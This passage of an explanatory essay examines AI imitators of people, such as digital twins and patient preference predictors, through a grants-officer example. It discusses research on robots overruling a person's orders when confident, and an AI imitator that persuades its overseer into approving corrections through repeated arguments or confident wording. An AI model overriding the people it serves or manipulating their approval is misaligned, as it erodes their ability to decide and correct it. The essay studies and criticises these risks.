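| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The extra answers helped the twins tell people apart but hardly improved their accuracy. On average, a twin's answer was 0.252 of the scale away from the person's answer and only 0.175 away from the answer of a model given no information about the person. The twins' answers had moved only part of the way from the model's default towards the person's. If a model's default is to treat all towns alike, a twin of the officer might give her town two or three points instead of eight.

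The low correlation is not entirely due to the model. When Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' real answers to the new questions, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers may contain too little information about how someone will respond to something new, but that doesn't explain why the twins' answers leaned in particular directions.

The twins were more likely than the people they copied to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers, and they often avoided the inconsistencies that people show when choosing between products. Peng and colleagues suspect that these differences come from the underlying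 language model's training text, human feedback or standing instructions, but they did not test this.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that twins built from the same set of people showed too few human biases. They looked for 16 effects that psychologists associate with biased judgement. The best of their six language models reproduced 11, and the others between five and seven. An irrelevant number can skew people's estimates of how many countries Africa has, but three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, more than 92% of the time. In a task where the best strategy is always to bet on the more likely outcome, every model did so, compared with 30% of people.

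Some of what disappeared may have been values, even though a designer might welcome all of this as error correction. The list of 16 includes omission bias, the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than harm caused by doing nothing. In a vaccine scenario that tests for it, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but twins built on five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Some of the people who refuse may be confused about the risks, but others may hold the common moral view that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A twin that accepts the vaccine on their behalf no longer reflects that view, even if it also removes some confusion.

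More information about the person only partly helps. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that richer self-reports, including interviews, reduced most of the distortions that Peng and colleagues describe, but made twins less hyper-rational in only one task, the prisoner's dilemma.

Asking outsiders whether a twin seems realistic is also unreliable. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes and questioned unfamiliar ones. Outsiders might approve a twin of the officer that gave her town twenty points, because they expect small-town officials to favor their own towns. That twin would misrepresent her as badly as one that gave the town nothing.

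### Preferences that should not be passed on

Copying the person faithfully is not always a good aim either. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should leave some human preferences out of AI systems. They cite surveys in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. Using connections is a sensible response to corrupt institutions, but a model that coached everyone to do so would help keep those institutions corrupt. They also point out that developers already resist some preferences. Raters tend to reward answers that agree with them, for example, and developers treat the resulting flattery as a defect.

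One proposal is a minimum standard under which a system should solve the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful, even when breaking those limits would help. For example, an imitator could not falsely tell the officer that a distant club was about to close to make her feel better about funding it. Beyond this minimum, systems should adapt to people's language, customs and views on contested trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism.

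The home-town bonus seems to belong among the trade-offs, because no outside test shows that loyalty to a place is mistaken and an imitator can apply the bonus honestly. Kazeev and Phan list favouritism towards one's own group among the habits that sustain corruption, but they are concerned with selective and hidden enforcement of rules, and a published eight-point bonus is neither selective nor hidden. If the foundation's charter required equal treatment of all towns, the bonus would no longer belong among the trade-offs, and the imitator could cite the charter.

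This proposal largely avoids value substitution because developers would publish the floor, give reasons for it and let affected people challenge it. The defence is weaker where Kazeev and Phan say that the floor reflects what people aspire to rather than what their choices reveal. Someone who rejects the floor could fairly reply that they have no such aspiration, and Berlin would agree. A safer argument is that a forged budget cheats donors and applicants, whatever the forger aspires to.

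Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop searching for a person's true preferences and instead have everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiate standards for its role. They say a good assistant avoids assuming it knows what a person wants, carrying preferences from one setting into another, or pretending to know the best answer to a hard choice. It lets the person's values change without steering them, and may refuse to harm others. They fear that a single AI built to satisfy humanity's combined preferences would in practice impose its creators' values.

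For the foundation, this might mean a meeting of the officer, the trustees, donors and groups from across the county. Suppose they agree that the imitator may give local groups up to five points. The officer loses three points, but nobody claims that she wanted five all along.

Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values can negotiate bad standards, which the procedure then makes respectable. For instance, a majority at the meeting might agree to exclude Travellers' groups. A floor that forbids unlawful discrimination would rule this out, so the two proposals work better together. Neither proposal completely removes the designer's influence, because someone still has to draft the floor and decide whom to invite to the meeting.

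### Leaving a habit alone is a choice too

A designer accused of replacing a person's values with their own can rightly reply that declining to correct someone is also a choice. An engineer who knows that the rowing club is registered, but builds an imitation of the officer that refuses it anyway, shares the blame for the refusals. "We only copied her" would be an even worse excuse if the officer marked down applicants with foreign surnames.

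But removing a value is more presumptuous than keeping it. An engineer who keeps the home-town bonus attributes to the officer something she does and readily admits, but if he removes it and still uses her name, he credits her with a view she would deny holding. She can also notice a habit in her own records and change it, but she can't reverse a deletion nobody has told her about.

The reply is therefore a good argument for openly refusing to copy where copying would do harm. The engineer should build an imitator that ignores surnames, and tell the officer and the trustees that he has done so. His reason is that the applicants are entitled to equal treatment. That reason holds whether or not the officer would agree on reflection.

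### How to check for substitution

Some checks need only the finished imitator. The designer can give it pairs of applications that are identical except for the town. If the scores differ by eight points, the imitator has kept the bonus, but if they differ by only 0.4, most of the bonus has been lost and someone should find out why. The same check works for any other value the officer has named.

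The designer can also run the imitator without the files of the person it imitates, much as Peng and colleagues ran a model that knew nothing about the person. Suppose that on a hundred applications the imitator has never seen, removing the files changes its scores by an average of three points, while its scores with the files are nine points away from hers. Most of its judgement then comes from something other than her files.

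Other checks are for the designer. Before training starts, the engineer can write down what the officer could say or do to make him restore the bonus. If he can't think of anything, he isn't treating her as an authority on her own values. He can also draft an honest version of the refusal letter: "The officer would have funded this project, and we have overruled her." If he would send the original letter but not this one, he is using her name to justify a decision he is unwilling to defend as his own.

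The hardest check is whether the engineer would make the same correction if it went against his own views. Suppose the files had instead shown the officer taking eight points off groups from her own town because she was afraid of looking partial. An engineer who removes every effect of the town on principle would remove this one too, and more money would go to her town. If he would admire the penalty and leave it in, he has been correcting her towards his own values. An engineer who removes both bonuses and penalties passes this check, but he has still decided on her behalf that towns don't matter.

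## When to copy, when to correct and when to ask

An imitator can have the right correction and still lack the authority to make it. The grants officer's sister might know that the rowing club was registered, but she still couldn't sign the grant. How much authority an imitator needs depends on what people use it for, and some uses call for no corrections at all.

### Purposes that need the mistakes

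Suppose the foundation wants to know whether a redesigned budget form would reduce addition errors, and tries both forms on an imitator of the officer. If the imitator copies her errors, it might get 12% of the totals wrong on the old form and 5% on the new one, which suggests that the new form helps. An imitator with a calculator would get every total right on both forms, so the test couldn't show whether the new form helps. Researchers who use digital twins in place of human participants have the same problem when the twins lack human biases.

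A chess player preparing for a match may want a practice opponent that plays like her rival. If the rival mishandles a certain endgame in four games out of ten, the practice opponent should mishandle it as often. Lowering the temperature let Zhang and colleagues' model outplay the players it learned from, but it would make this opponent less useful for practice, because the opponent would play the endgame correctly every time.

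An imitation that serves as a record of someone's views also needs to keep their mistakes. A historian might ask why the foundation never funded the rowing club, and the true answer is that the officer had confused it with another club. An imitator that had corrected her belief could not give that answer. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) describes companies that sell chatbots imitating dead relatives. A granddaughter who asks such a chatbot what her grandmother thought about divorce wants her grandmother's opinion, including any prejudice in it.

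When an imitator acts on someone's behalf, the mistakes it copies affect real people, such as the rowers who don't get their grant. One model can both predict a person and act for them if the designer keeps the two outputs separate. The imitator could predict that the officer would refuse the club and separately recommend checking the register. The engineer would then correct only the recommendation, and anyone could compare it with the prediction to see what he had changed.

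### What a robot gains by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what a person loses if an imitator acting for them simply follows orders. In the paper's model, a person and a robot share the same reward function, but only the person knows it. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The reward for an action a is θ·φ(a), where φ(a) lists the action's features and θ gives the weight the person puts on each. The robot has to infer θ from the orders, some of which are mistakes because the person is only noisily rational.

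Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the extra reward the robot can expect from its own choice compared with following the order:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so a robot can gain only by sometimes disobeying.

The main theorem concerns a robot that averages over the weights the person might have, giving more influence to those that fit the orders so far, and takes the action that scores highest under the average. If its model of the person is right, this robot never has a negative Δ. The proof uses the fact that the reward is a weighted sum, so an action's expected reward is its features multiplied by the average weights. The robot picks the action with the highest expected reward, and the ordered action is one of the options, so the robot's choice can't have a lower expected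 reward than the ordered action. Milli and colleagues also prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the person always gives the best order.

The robot still takes the order into account, because the order is evidence about what the person wants. Suppose the officer must choose between funding a local club and a distant one. One of them is worth a point more to her, so she orders the better one 73% of the time. She orders the distant club. If the imitator was 90% sure beforehand that the local club was better, her order lowers that to 77%, and the imitator funds the local club anyway. If it was only 60% sure, her order lowers that to 36%, and it obeys. Once it knows her values for certain, it overrules the 27% of her orders that are mistakes and gains a point each time, so Δ is 0.27.

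The researchers then ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, drawing the weights and features at random. Their robot used the single set of weights that made the orders most likely, which is easier to compute than an average. As it saw more orders, its advantage rose towards the maximum, and its obedience fell until it followed only the best orders. People who made more mistakes gained more in the end, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted. This simpler robot also has two safety benefits: it follows a person's first order whenever any robot that infers weights would, and it acts the same even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is.

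### When the robot's list is incomplete

All of this assumes that the robot's list of features includes everything the person cares about. Suppose three clubs have each asked for £8,000. They would reach 300, 375 and 450 young people, and the middle one is in the officer's town. Under the reward function guessed earlier, they are worth −2, 3.5 and 1 points, so she orders the robot to fund the middle one. A robot that considers only reach and cost will fund the largest club if it infers that she wants to reach more people, and the smallest if it infers that she wants to reach fewer. If it funds the largest, she ends up 2.5 points worse off than if it had followed her order.

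In the simulations, too, the robot obeyed less than it should have when the researchers removed features that mattered, and its advantage could become negative. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it needed to at first but eventually reached the full advantage. A designer who isn't sure whether the officer cares about her town should therefore put the town on the list.

Milli and colleagues also suggest how a robot could detect that its list of features is incomplete. It obeys the first ten orders whatever they are. For each one, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action using those weights. If the list is complete, the robot's choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, as with the middle club, the robot treats its list as incomplete and goes on obeying. In the simulations,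 this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

This check can miss a gap when there are few options. If the officer picks a local club that reaches 300 people over a distant one that reaches 450, the robot can explain her choice by assuming that she wants to reach fewer people. This explanation is wrong, but it fits her choice, so the check doesn't detect the gap in the list.

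Designers could easily leave out a feature for whether the person minds being overruled. Each time the imitator corrects one of the officer's mistakes, she gains a point from the better grant. If she loses more than a point from being overruled, she is worse off even though every correction was right. She may also have to answer to the trustees for grants she ordered the imitator not to make. Whether to obey an order also depends on who gives it. In the researchers' example, a car should let its owner take over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

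The robot in the model cannot ask, only obey or disobey, so all its gains come from disobedience. A real imitator could tell the officer that her past orders suggest she would prefer the local club, and then do whatever she decides. If she recognises her mistakes when she sees them, she gets most of the same benefit and still makes the decision herself. Milli and colleagues favour robots that eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but want them to err on the side of obedience for now.

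### Cars that drive better than their owners

People may not know that they want an imitator to behave differently from them. The students in Basu and colleagues' driving study tended to prefer a more cautious style than their own, and often thought the style they preferred was theirs. They could make this mistake because the researchers had changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed the steering to stop students recognising their own drives by their quirks.

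The researchers scored each style's defensiveness by averaging measures such as the gap to the car in front and the distance at which the driver began to brake. Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. The styles students preferred correlated closely in defensiveness with the styles they thought were their own (.86), but those correlated only loosely with their actual styles (.40).

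The students did not always prefer caution. On a task where a slowing car forced a lane change, several had driven more defensively than the defensive style, and on average they chose a bolder style than their own. One complained that the car had left more room than they would have, although it was replaying that student's own drive.

An instruction to "drive like me" is therefore ambiguous. A car that copied the owner's driving would follow the instruction literally, but a more cautious car might be closer to what the owner meant. Basu and colleagues see an advantage in the more cautious car because passengers will probably accept its improved style and mistake it for their own. But passengers who make that mistake haven't agreed to a change, because they don't know there was one. The manufacturer could easily tell them that the car leaves longer gaps than they do, and give them a control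 to shorten the gaps.

### When nobody can ask the person

When patients are unconscious or too confused to decide, someone else has to decide for them. *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) compares three rules for doing this. Under the best-interest standard, the decision-maker does what is best for the patient. Under the precedent autonomy standard, the decision-maker carries out a choice the patient made earlier. Under substituted judgement, the decision-maker chooses what the patient would choose now if they were competent, meaning able to understand the decision and reason about it. Here the decision-maker, usually a relative, imitates the patient.

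Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a 2006 review of 16 studies. In these studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other representatives considered imaginary scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke. The patients said what they would want, and their representatives predicted the answers correctly about 68% of the time. Representatives whom the patient had chosen did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

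Even a high score may be weak evidence that a relative knows what the patient wants. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and relatives whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after an imaginary stroke. The relatives were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so answering yes for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. The relatives identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

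Shalowitz and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On fairly easy scenarios, the rule predicted patients' wishes correctly 78.5% of the time, and relatives did so 78.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that people have to decide whether it matters more what decision gets made or who makes it.

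*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after researchers told them that relatives often don't know what the patient wants. Relatives gave a different view in the interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, where a major theme was that they should control how the decision is made. Of the 26 people interviewed, all of whom had made decisions for patients, 21 supported using software to predict what patients want. The other five wouldn't use it because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient.

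### A predictor for one patient

Earp and colleagues propose training a language model on a patient's words and choices, such as emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to make the decision, and how sure they would be about both. It could predict that a particular young woman would want to stay on a feeding tube even if most women like her would not.

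Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that predicting a patient's preferences isn't enough to respect their autonomy. That requires understanding the patient's reasons, which comes from knowing the person. They also worry that the model could fall back on opinions common in its general training data. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that it helps to know whether a grandfather wants treatment even if nobody knows why. That seems right if the prediction is accurate, but a relative who knows his reasons has a better chance of noticing when it is wrong.

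Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a dilemma for the proposal. If the records show what the patient wanted, relatives can read them and also see when the patient said it, to whom, and perhaps whether it was a joke. If the records don't show it, the model will still produce a plausible answer in the patient's style, and nobody will be able to tell that it is a guess. Marchegiani would have software find the relevant passages and quote them with their dates and sources, leaving the decision to the family and doctors.

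The dilemma is less severe when the records contain many weak clues. Forty remarks about independence, pain and family might together indicate what a patient would choose even if none did alone, and a model might weigh them better than a frightened relative could. Showing the remarks beside the prediction would let the family see how much evidence supports it, which is a reason to combine the two tools.

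In recent tests, the predictors were about as accurate as relatives. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a prototype that Starke and Jox helped to build, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It was up to 70.6% accurate at predicting whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and did better than their partners. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, correctly predicted individuals' treatment choices about 70% of the time. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

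A sophisticated model can also learn less about a person than a simple one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) showed language models 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, but the examples hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time.

None of these tests shows how well a predictor would do for someone who is actually incapacitated. Earp and colleagues accept in their 2026 reply that nobody can confirm such a prediction. The patient can't answer at the time, and may die. Patients who recover may have been changed by the illness, so their later opinion may differ from the one they would have given before it.

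### The patient's choice or a better one

A model could aim for the choice the patient would have made or an improved version of it. The patient described earlier refuses blood because she believes that one bag in ten carries HIV. If she is now unconscious, a model trained on her messages will predict that she refuses, while one that also corrects her belief will predict that she accepts.

Substituted judgement means predicting what she would choose if she were competent, and competent people can have false beliefs. But if she were awake, a doctor would tell her the hospital's test results before she decided, so it is reasonable to predict what she would choose after an ordinary consultation. That consultation would correct her belief about the blood, but an ordinary consultation would not change the Jehovah's Witness's refusal. This standard also rules out predicting what either patient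 would want after ten years of studying philosophy.

It is harder to predict what the patient would have chosen if her mistake had been corrected, because her messages may contain dozens of remarks about infected blood and no example of her changing her mind when a doctor corrected her. A predictor should therefore report both choices and why they differ. For example, it could report that she would have refused because of a false belief about infection, but would probably have accepted after hearing the test results. If it reported only that she would probably have accepted, her family couldn't judge whether the correction was sound.

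Even a perfect prediction may not settle what to do. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses the philosopher Daniel Brudney's argument that the moral claim is stronger for some patients than for others. A lifelong, devout Jehovah's Witness and a recent, half-hearted convert might both refuse blood. Brudney thinks the lifelong Witness's refusal should count for much more, because it expresses values the patient has long held, thought about and built a life around.

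The argument is a reason not to let a passing remark in an old email decide whether someone lives, but it also gives the people judging the patient a lot of power. A doctor who thinks the refusal foolish can easily conclude that the convert's faith was shallow, and the convert is unconscious and can't object.

### Getting permission

The officer is at her desk, so the engineer can ask her before every correction, agree with her in advance on which types of correction to allow, or let the imitator make corrections that she can see and reverse.

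Asking each time leaves every decision with her, but it takes time. If the imitator proposes corrections on 180 applications a year and she needs ten minutes to consider each one, she will spend 30 hours a year on them. She may start approving them without reading. The engineer could warn her that he will occasionally plant a plainly wrong correction, and then count how many of those she approves. If she approves six out of ten, her approval of the other corrections is weak evidence that they are right.

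She could hand the approvals to another model. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) studies a similar question, whether a language model can decide access requests using a statement of the user's privacy preferences. But a second model would then be imitating the officer, and someone would have to decide which of the officer's mistakes it should copy.

Agreeing on types of correction in advance takes much less of her time. She might allow the imitator to correct sums, check the register and ignore reading order. But somebody has to decide what each type includes. If she agrees that it may "correct factual errors", the engineer might take that as permission to remove the home-town bonus after finding that another funder also supports her town. She may have meant only sums and registrations. It would help to name some things the permission doesn't cover, starting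 with the bonus.

Advance instructions also fail in medicine. Earp and colleagues note that they often don't cover the situation that arises, and *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the treatment orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. Permission can also go out of date, so it needs an end date. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues had 15 people train an AI agent to speak for them in planning future medical care, and concluded that designers must work out who oversees such an agent and when it should stop acting.

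If a correction is easy to undo, the imitator can make it, show her the change and let her reverse it. For example, it could rescore an application, mark the change and wait two weeks before sending the letter. This fails if she doesn't look, because the imitator can't tell from her silence whether she agrees or is on holiday. It also fails when the effects are permanent, as when a club has already spent £8,000 on a roof or a patient has been allowed to die.

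All three rely on her approval as evidence, but a persuasive model can persuade her to approve. Suppose the imitator has five justifications for a change, each with an independent 30% chance of convincing her. If it may try them all, the chance that she eventually agrees is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This can happen without the model intending it. If the engineer trains it to propose corrections that she approves, training will favour whatever wording wins her approval. That wording may also sound too confident. Earp and colleagues warn that a language model's confident tone doesn't depend on how likely it is to be right.

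Asking her whether she recognises herself in the result doesn't solve this. Annoni and colleagues suggest that, ideally, the person being imitated would judge that they could have said what the imitator says and would endorse it. The students in the driving study made that kind of judgement about their own driving, and many got it wrong.

The engineer can take some fairly simple precautions, such as settling the wording of a proposal before she sees it, allowing only one attempt, and having someone who opposes the change write the case against it. He can also test how easily the model persuades her by having it argue as well as it can for cutting the home-town bonus to four points and, some months later, equally hard for raising it to twelve. If she agrees both times, he has learned how persuasive the model is but not what she wants for her town, and he should leave the bonus at eight.
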